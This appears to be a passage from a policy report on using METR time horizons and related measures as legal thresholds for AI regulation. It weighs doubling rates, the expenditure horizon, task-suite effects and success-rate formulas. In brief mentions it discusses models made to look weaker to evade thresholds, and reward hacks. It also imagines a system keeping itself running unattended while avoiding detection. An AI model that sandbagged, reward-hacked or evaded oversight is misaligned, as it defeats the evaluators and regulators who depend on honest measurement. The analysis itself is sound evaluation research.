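| Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours | Horizon 12 months before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.3 months | 2.6 hours |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 18 months | 51 hours |

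At the current pace, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, public models have already passed the level that would have given a legislature a year's notice. A legislature that relied on a seven-month doubling time would have set its warning level at 51 hours. If the current pace continued, it would get about six months' notice from that level instead of 12.

A regulator would have less time than this, because it learns of a new model's horizon late. METR warns that there can be a long gap between starting a measurement and publishing it, and that its published figures are not a complete record of the most capable models. Developers may also use a model internally before releasing it. If three of the 9.5 months pass before a result is public, and the regulator needs six months to consult on rules and issue them, it has about two weeks left.

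Past forecasts show how much a change in the trend matters. In March 2025, METR told the US government that AI systems would handle month-long tasks within five years, or by early 2030, if its trend continued. About a year later, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* put the date at 2029. In April, Lee (2026) put it at 2028 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The calculation from November's figures gives roughly September 2027. These forecasts rest on different assumptions, but a legislature that had planned around the first one could have lost up to two and a half years of preparation time within 20 months.

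The trend seems to have changed because training methods did. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It cautions that the acceleration may be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a large share of developers' computing budgets. November's doubling time shows no such slowdown yet. Another new method could just as well speed growth up, and nobody can predict that from the existing curve.

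Measurement errors are a smaller problem for the warning. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or about one month out of 9.5. If the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the crossing date by about four months. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger workers, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

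Hours of human work are better suited to scheduling preparations than to triggering them on an exact date. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope, and says it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is right for a forecast, because the difference amounts to only six weeks of progress at the current pace. But under a law with a 14-hour threshold, it would determine whether a developer had any duties.

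### How the rivals compare

The alternatives to hours each do well on some criteria and badly on others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Unit | Clarity | Cost to check | Closeness to risk | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human task duration | Familiar, but needs careful definition | Moderate once the tasks exist | Fairly close for autonomous work, poor for help with weapons | Moderate: developers can train on similar tasks |
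| Training compute | Exact but abstract | Low | Distant | Weak over time, as methods improve |
| Qualitative description | Easy to read, hard to apply | Low for a developer, high for a court | Close | Weak if developers judge themselves |
| Share of experts outperformed | Familiar | High: needs many experts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Help given to a human user | Fairly clear | High: needs trials with people | Very close for misuse | Moderate: depends on the trial's design |
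| Research speed-up | Clear in principle | Very high: needs access to the company | Very close for automated AI research | Weak: the company holds the evidence |

A qualitative description can capture exactly what a lawmaker fears, but people who know a model well may disagree about whether the model fits it. When Anthropic asked 18 people about its model Claude Mythos Preview, four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. With a threshold in hours, experts could settle their disagreements about the test tasks before anyone knew how a particular model would score.

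A percentile of human experts, although it sounds simpler than hours of work, means little as a threshold unless the law also says how long everyone gets. METR told the US government in 2025 that AI systems matched the 37th percentile of experts on the RE-Bench research problems, but AI agents on RE-Bench tend to beat people who have little time and lose to people who have more. Percentiles also can't measure further improvement once a model beats every expert.

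For some kinds of misuse, the best option is to measure how much a model helps its users. In "uplift" experiments, people attempt steps of a dangerous task either with the model or with ordinary tools such as search engines, and the threshold is how much better the people with the model do. A time horizon on software tasks can't replace this measurement, because a model may give a would-be attacker useful advice even if it can't complete any long task alone.

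Uplift is much harder to measure for AI research. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and around twofold in its own work, and urges caution about both. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code, but that doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research. Whether a law with a threefold threshold applied could depend on which of these figures a court accepted.

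Research speed-up is the unit most closely linked to the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can respond, and Anthropic already uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's attempt to measure it shows that this is difficult even with unusual access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) depended on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

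*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to three times. A threshold of twofold acceleration lies well inside that interval. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Time horizons also have wide intervals, but outsiders can measure them on any public model without seeing a company's records.

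That independence makes hours harder to manipulate than a speed-up, but they are still vulnerable. Developers could train on METR's tasks to make their models look stronger, so METR keeps many of the tasks private and requires the companies that run models for it not to retain the data. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would instead have an incentive to make its model look weaker.

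### Counting dollars instead of hours

In July 2026 METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which deals with two weaknesses of the time horizon. A time horizon records only success or failure, even when a task has a range of possible scores. It also doesn't fully specify how much the AI system may spend, which matters if an agent can keep improving its answer until running it has cost as much as paying a person, or more.

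The expenditure horizon is meant for problems where people can always improve the result a little, such as making a program faster. METR plots the improvement against the money spent, once for people and once for an AI agent. The agent typically makes faster progress at first and then slows down. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

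METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

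The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026, and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and on experiments. METR then re-tested their solutions, because small differences in training time can be noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. These amounts are far below the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the whole contest.

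The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold change in the assumption changes the result 120-fold. The ranking of the two best models can also change, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead under the lowest estimate.

Dollars are as familiar to a lawmaker as hours, and they include the cost of computing, which may limit AI research more than labour does. But wages and computing prices change, so a threshold in dollars would need regular adjustment. Converting it into hours doesn't solve this. At $150 an hour, $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours, but experiments made up 70–90% of what most agents spent, and METR finds it awkward to express such costs as working time. The measure also covers only agents working alone on problems with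 a clear numerical goal, which much of AI research lacks.

The measure stops working if an agent remains the better buy at every budget, because the curves then never cross. METR notes that if this happened across all of advanced AI research, it would count as automated research under many developers' definitions. A regulator could treat the lack of a crossing point as a threshold, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

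### Does the number change anyone's decisions?

Sceptics say that the time horizon has shaped people's intuitions about AI more than their decisions. It helps researchers guess what models will be able to do next year, but it doesn't help a government decide how to respond. Investors have also used the time-horizon chart as a reason to put more money into AI, which people worried about its risks did not intend. These sceptics think evaluators should instead measure things that point to a particular remedy, such as how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning.

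Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the intuitions are accurate. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those Naam derived from OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Part of the gap may come from conversion, since Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general index of AI ability. Another part may arise because METR's test tasks are tidy.

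A number can support a decision when someone has said in advance what would follow from it, though the sceptics are right that the number alone binds nobody. METR did this when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1, extrapolating the time-horizon trend six months ahead and concluding that, if trends held, further development over that period would pose little risk from the threats it had considered. A statute could make this kind of reasoning binding by requiring a new assessment whenever the extrapolated horizon reaches a stated length.

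## How much does the figure depend on which tasks are tested?

The same model gets a different time horizon when the task suite changes. METR's confidence intervals show how much the figure might vary with another sample of similar tasks, but not how much it would change with a different kind of work.

### One model, many horizons

In July 2025 METR applied its method to fields other than software, estimating for each a model's horizon, the human task duration at which it succeeds half the time. METR reports in its note on the limits of the method that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use, in which a model looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter. This was partly because the models' perception was poor. Horizons in these fields outside software grew exponentially, much as they had in software.

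GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was 137 minutes. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, as for visual computer use, would be between 80 seconds and three and a half minutes. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every seven months, visual computer use trails software by three to four years. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it trails by 19 to 24 months. The ratio comes from 2025 models and may have changed since. A law that set a threshold in hours without naming the field could take effect years earlier or later, depending on which tests the regulator picked.

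The method also won't produce a usable horizon in every field, because it needs success to fall as tasks get longer. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark made from freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer would need, but OpenAI found that it did not correlate with a model's success rate. The reason is still unknown, according to METR's note. Perhaps price is a worse guide to hours than it seems, since a client in a hurry may pay more. Or perhaps hours are a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs. In that case, the slope β in METR's formula would be close to zero and the model would succeed about equally often at every length, so the formula could not identify a particular duration at which success falls to one half.

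Human time predicts success on METR's own tasks with an overall R² of about 0.8, but the fit is weaker among longer tasks. The overall figure includes the very short SWAA tasks. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay from December 2025, a reader left those tasks out and got an R² of 0.51. The slope hardly changed. Each doubling of human time lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points without the SWAA tasks and 7.2 with them. One of METR's researchers replied that R² naturally shrinks when tasks cover a narrower range of lengths. It would be zero if every task took 47 minutes, however much time matters in general.

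The reply is correct, and the steady slope supports it. But a legal threshold would lie among tasks that take people more than a minute, where human time accounts for about half of the variation in models' success and the rest depends on other features of the tasks. Fithian suggests reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially for newly proposed benchmarks of this kind. A regulator could ask for such plots before accepting a horizon in a new field.

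### Tidy tasks and messy work

Results also vary within software. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. A computer has to be able to score the result, which leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. By contrast, when a programmer repairs a busy online shop, customers keep ordering, a colleague may be editing the same code, and one wrong command can delete the day's sales records. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from these five differences and makes a much harsher critique.

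In METR's March 2025 results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. The point is fair, but a success rate without task lengths can't replace a time horizon. Even the messier half isn't a representative sample of real work, because it consists of tasks that a computer can score.

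Tasks also differ in how much context they require. METR's tasks are low-context, so a new hire or freelancer could do them. A high-context task depends on things that nobody has written down, such as why a colleague left an odd-looking line in the code. A model might fail at such a task even if an insider finishes it in ten minutes and the model can do ten-minute tasks from METR's suite almost every time.

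The figure also depends on how the results are judged. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, for example because it lacked adequate tests, broke the formatting rules or was poorly written. An automatic test would count such code as a success, so METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice. These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code.

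The best way to judge success under a law depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A program that breaks into a computer only has to work, so an automatic test may be enough. A human reviewer is the better judge of code that a research team will build on for months, because that code also has to be readable and reliable.

### Tasks that call for judgement

Some work is hard to score because people can't quickly tell whether it succeeded. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

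The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes several tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models had still improved, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use.

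In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is relevant to AI research because choosing a research direction also means weighing arguments long before any experiment can settle them. METR (2026) used a data set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tests of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up research at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers seem to delegate little of this sort of work. They used agents for more and more tasks during 2026, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote in August.

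These results are difficult to convert into hours. Placing a task like "design a useful evaluation" on METR's curve requires knowing how long it takes a person and what counts as success, and experts may disagree about what counts. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The gap between coding and judgement comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success, as in programming and mathematics. Because METR's time-horizon suite also relies on automatic checks, it tests models on the kind of work that best suits their training. METR acknowledges in its note that any task a computer can grade can also become a training exercise, so it would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers do to avoid overestimating real-world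 performance.

### Horizons inside the companies

Some evidence of how large the difference is in practice has been available since the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff, and Naam compares horizons from those data with three benchmark-based estimates. For the first two, Naam converts scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability into METR-style horizons. The third comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. All the figures are for 80% success.

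| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| For the same models as the internal data | 33 | 41 |
| For the leading models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The second row implies that the internal 80% horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

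OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. With each group placed at the geometric mean of its limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. March's lower success rates give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

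Two groups of tasks are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, the calculation may help explain why people disagree about the same company's progress. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam, who uses the 80% figure, finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends would predict.

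One of the three objections Naam has responded to is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure, and the critics have a point about the largest ratios. The best public models METR measured had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. If their 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as is usual, it is between four and a half and seven hours rather than 26.7. That would be roughly 20 to 35 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is well below 133 but in line with the 33 that Naam gets for matched models.

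Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, where the internal data come from. Comparing those data with results from the leading models could then confuse the difference between companies with the difference between tests and real work. This could explain part of the second row of the table, but not the first, which doesn't have this mismatch.

The third objection is about impossible tasks. Staff may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, because an idea doesn't work or a file no longer exists. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, since people have completed most of them. If a share p of the internal tasks is impossible, the success rate becomes

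P(success) = (1 − p) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is now the 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. If p is 10%, the model needs to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, this makes the measured 80% horizon 2.3 times shorter than it would be without impossible tasks. At 15% it is 5.5 times shorter, and at 19% about 40 times shorter. At 20% or more, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon.

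Impossible tasks could therefore explain the entire gap at 80% success if they made up nearly a fifth of the total. That share seems high but not absurd for research, although OpenAI's September analysis may have removed some impossible tasks by leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. At 50% success, a 19% share would shorten the horizon only by about half. The gap there is about twelvefold (27 hours against 2 hours 13 minutes), though the two figures are for different models.

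Much of the remaining difference may come from how OpenAI measures. It counts an agent as failing if a person has to correct it even once, and it used a model to estimate the human durations rather than timing people. Company work also requires more context than METR's tasks. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to check, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Naam is right that the benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of task a researcher can safely hand over, but METR's measurement could still be right for the tasks in its suite.

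A regulator would have to choose between the two. Internal data show what a model does in real use, but the company holds the records and its staff decide what to delegate. If researchers gave better models harder work, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved.

### How few tasks can carry the result

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The horizons of the leading models moved through this range in 2025, so those 14 tasks strongly influenced a chart that investors and policymakers were watching.

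*How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take humans one to two hours, although METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon came out lower because the model failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity because the skill also helps attackers. If so, that caution lowered the model's overall horizon.

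One more success among 14 tasks raises the success rate by seven percentage points. Near the middle of GPT-5's curve, the success rate changes by about 14 points per doubling of task length, so a seven-point increase lengthens the horizon by half a doubling, or about 40%. The effect is smaller in METR's calculation because the curve is also fitted to results from much shorter and longer tasks. Those results make the estimate more stable, but they also make it harder to see how little evidence there is near the horizon. When a reader estimated horizons mainly from tasks of similar length, the intervals became wider, though the overall trend was about the same.

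Small differences in the total score also turn into large differences in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the combined suite and GPT-5 scored 70%, according to a commenter on the essay, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. Most of this gap follows from the wide range of task lengths. The original tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about six points to the score. The essay's author reproduced the exponential trend from total scores, without knowing which tasks each model had solved.

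The author took this as a sign that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. A METR employee disagreed and showed that a quite different curve also produced an exponential trend. In the employee's view, the trend arises because each doubling of human time covers roughly the same number of tasks and models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This answers the complaint about the curve, but it also means that the number of hours depends on which tasks the test makers put in the suite.

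METR has since added longer tasks, so the gap between one and four hours matters less. New gaps are likely near the limit of what the best models can do, because long tasks are expensive to build and take people many hours to attempt.

A suite with few tasks is also easier to train towards. HCAST supplied most of the longer tasks, and METR's paper on it describes what each one is about. A developer could use those descriptions to generate similar exercises, or pay a data vendor to write them, perhaps without any thought of METR. Many of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour range involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has openly worked on both for its coding models. The essay's author is concerned that the horizon measures precisely the skills that developers are trying hardest to improve, and so may be a poor guide to other skills, but does not accuse anyone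 of cheating.

Models may also have memorised some answers during training, since about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of related HCAST tasks in METR's suite. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Success on those tasks is therefore less informative, although this doesn't prove that any model memorised an answer. Keeping solutions secret helps prevent memorisation, but it doesn't prevent practice on similar problems.

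### One threshold for everything, or one for each field

A general threshold would have to combine horizons that differ widely between fields. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours in software, 40 hours in mathematics and 30 minutes in visual computer use. The geometric mean is 9.3 hours. If the regulator adds another field in which the model manages only 30 minutes, the mean drops to 4.5 hours. If the threshold were eight hours, the developer would have good reason to argue for the extra test, because it would move the model below the threshold.

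The law could use the model's best or worst field instead of an average. The best field (40 hours) makes sense if one strong ability is enough to cause the harm, and the worst (30 minutes) makes sense if the harm requires ability in every field. Neither is a good general rule, because a best-field threshold would capture a model that excels at mathematics and little else, while a worst-field threshold would miss one that can run a long cyberattack but can't use a mouse.

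A cybersecurity threshold would count only cybersecurity tasks, so a developer could not offset a strong result there with weak results in other fields. Safety assessments already separate some dangers by field. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate assessments for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The drawback is that every field needs its own full set of tasks. If the 14 tasks between one and four hours had been divided evenly among software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each field would have had about five. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, which makes the horizon about 2.7 times as long near the middle of GPT-5's curve. A court would be unlikely to uphold a finding that depended on the result of one task.

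Even a single field can contain very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents had success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If the tasks were equally long, and success fell with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the horizon would be about 20 times as long for monitoring as for coding. A threshold for AI research would therefore have to fix how much of the test each kind of work makes up, and how much calls for judgement. If the test included only coding that a computer can check, a model could cross the threshold while still choosing poor experiments. That might be acceptable for an early warning, but not for a rule that treats the model as a replacement for researchers.

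## Which success rate and test conditions should count?

A threshold in hours needs to specify more than the mix of tasks. A model's horizon is much shorter if it must almost never fail than if it only has to succeed half the time. The horizon also depends on the software around the model, how much computing it may use and how the evaluator handles cheating. For example, in November 2025 METR published the horizon of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under several different conditions.

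### Converting between success rates

METR's fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. Setting the curve equal to p and solving for the task length gives

hₚ = h₅₀ × 2^(−logit(p)/β)

Here h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, β is the slope, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the natural log of the odds of success. The logit is zero at 50%, 1.386 at 80% (odds of four to one) and 4.595 at 99% (odds of 99 to one). Dividing the logit by β gives the number of times the 50% horizon must be halved to get the horizon at success rate p.

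METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These horizons are log₂(162/30), or 2.43, halvings apart, so the slope β is 1.386/2.43, or about 0.57. That is typical, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average on the original task suite at roughly 0.6. At a 99% success rate, the formula gives a horizon of 36 seconds, about eight halvings (4.595/0.57) below the 50% horizon.

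That last figure is unreliable because the extrapolation magnifies errors. If the model's 80% horizon were 60 minutes and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon would be six minutes, ten times the figure above. METR's interval for the 80% horizon runs from nine to 80 minutes, so a value of 60 is quite possible.

METR also fits each model's curve with only two numbers, so results at one end of the curve affect the other end. For *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the analyst altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR's curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success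 rate on long tasks. Under a law with a ten-hour threshold at 50%, a model could therefore escape the law's requirements by becoming more reliable on easy tasks.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of them. The original suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. A model with a 95% success rate would pass all 14 about half the time, and its score would then be the same as that of a model that never fails.

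To measure a 99% horizon, the tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. In the original suite, a 36-second horizon falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks.

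### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Extrapolation would be safer with a good theory of why agents fail on longer tasks. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a very simple one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate is then

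S(t) = 2^(−t/h₅₀)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why a system that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. Ord's rationale resembles Fogelson and colleagues' model of independent steps, and suggests that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

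On this theory, the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for four models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 52 minutes | about 30 minutes |
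| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the predicted 52 minutes fall within METR's interval, so that result alone doesn't refute the theory. But the prediction is too high for all four models, and for Opus 4.6 it is more than three times METR's estimate. METR's choice of curve may explain part of the gap, since it found that reasonable alternatives raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Even doubling the estimate for Opus 4.6 would leave it far below the prediction. The model's 80% horizon is also only a tenth of its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon were the usual four to six times its 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be two or three hours.

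Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, on METR's data. The curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h₅₀)^k), where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. When k is one, this is Ord's formula. When k is below one, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below one for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord found this convincing and withdrew the original hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

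METR's data aren't enough to tell which of the two remaining curves is better. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others. The two curves agree closely in the middle and differ at the ends, as the figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show when all three curves share its 50% horizon.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
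|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36 seconds | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 52 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 10% | 39 hours | 9 hours | 20 hours |

Ord reports an even larger gap at 99% success, where the Weibull horizon is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. A court applying a 99% threshold would have to choose between the formulas with almost no evidence to guide it.

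*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a falling failure rate across a collection of different tasks can't show that agents become more dependable as a task goes on, because such results mix up what happens during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would pass 59% of one-hour tasks. If it failed at one constant rate across all tasks, it would pass 35% of two-hour tasks (0.59 squared), but it actually passes 47%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

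Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task avoid much of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline in success across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length. The speed of decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, where an early wrong edit spoils everything after it. Ord's idea may therefore be roughly right for many single kinds of work and still fail for a mixed suite like METR's. This gives regulators a reason not to infer reliability in one kind of work from a curve that METR fitted to many.

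### Matching the rate to the danger

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest to estimate, and no danger begins at exactly 50%. The success rate that should count depends on whether someone can try again after a failure and recognise a success.

An attacker who wants to break into a computer can often make repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22. The 10% horizon is then more informative than the 50% horizon. For some tasks, a single success is enough. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that any success rate would be transformative for a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, and that a higher rate is a bonus. The same would be true of a harmful discovery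 that other people can copy.

Retrying helps much less when the user can't judge the results. A novice gets limited use from ten sets of laboratory instructions if only one is correct and they can't tell which. Failed attempts can also set the user back, because a clumsy break-in may alert the defenders. A low success rate is therefore the right standard for harms where the user can easily recognize success and loses little by failing.

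Unattended operation needs much higher reliability. A system trying to keep itself running without human help would have to pay for computers and avoid detection for months. If it has to complete 100 tasks and one failure would end the attempt, it needs a 99.3% success rate on each task for an even chance overall. METR makes a similar point about automated research. Reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that people hardly need to check.

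However, writing a high success rate into the law makes the threshold take effect later. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% horizon is 2.43 doublings below the 50% horizon. If both double every 3.6 months, a threshold at 80% takes effect almost nine months after one with the same number of hours at 50%. At 99%, the delay would be about two and a half years. During that delay, a system that fails on one task in five could do serious damage before its first important mistake.

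A better solution is to keep the 50% rate, which METR can estimate best, and set the threshold's length in hours according to the harm. Suppose legislators worry about 40-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.57, a model that succeeds at 20% of them has a 50% horizon of 7.4 hours, and a model that succeeds at 80% has one of 216 hours. Legislators could use the lower figure for harms that allow many attempts and the higher one for harms that need reliability. They could reduce these figures somewhat to give early warning.

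This conversion works best if all models have the same slope. METR found some support for that assumption when it left out families of tasks and predicted the results on them, as a single slope for all models did better than a separate slope for each. With a common slope, the choice of rate would mostly affect how a threshold is stated, since 40 hours at 50% would be practically the same rule as eight hours at 80%. A common slope would also change models' horizons, lowering the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over eight.

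Where a danger depends on near-perfect reliability, a regulator could test reliability directly at one task length. Three hundred varied one-hour tasks would be expensive, but far less so than 300 in every length band, and the result would not depend on the shape of a fitted curve.

### Flawed tasks and cheating

METR recalculated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in several ways to check that it had not badly underestimated the model. The results did not change its view that the model posed little risk, but they would matter under a fixed threshold.

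| Conditions | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As reported | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven flawed tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting reward hacks as successes | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
| With OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 hour |

With a four-hour threshold, the model would be covered only if the evaluator made both changes.

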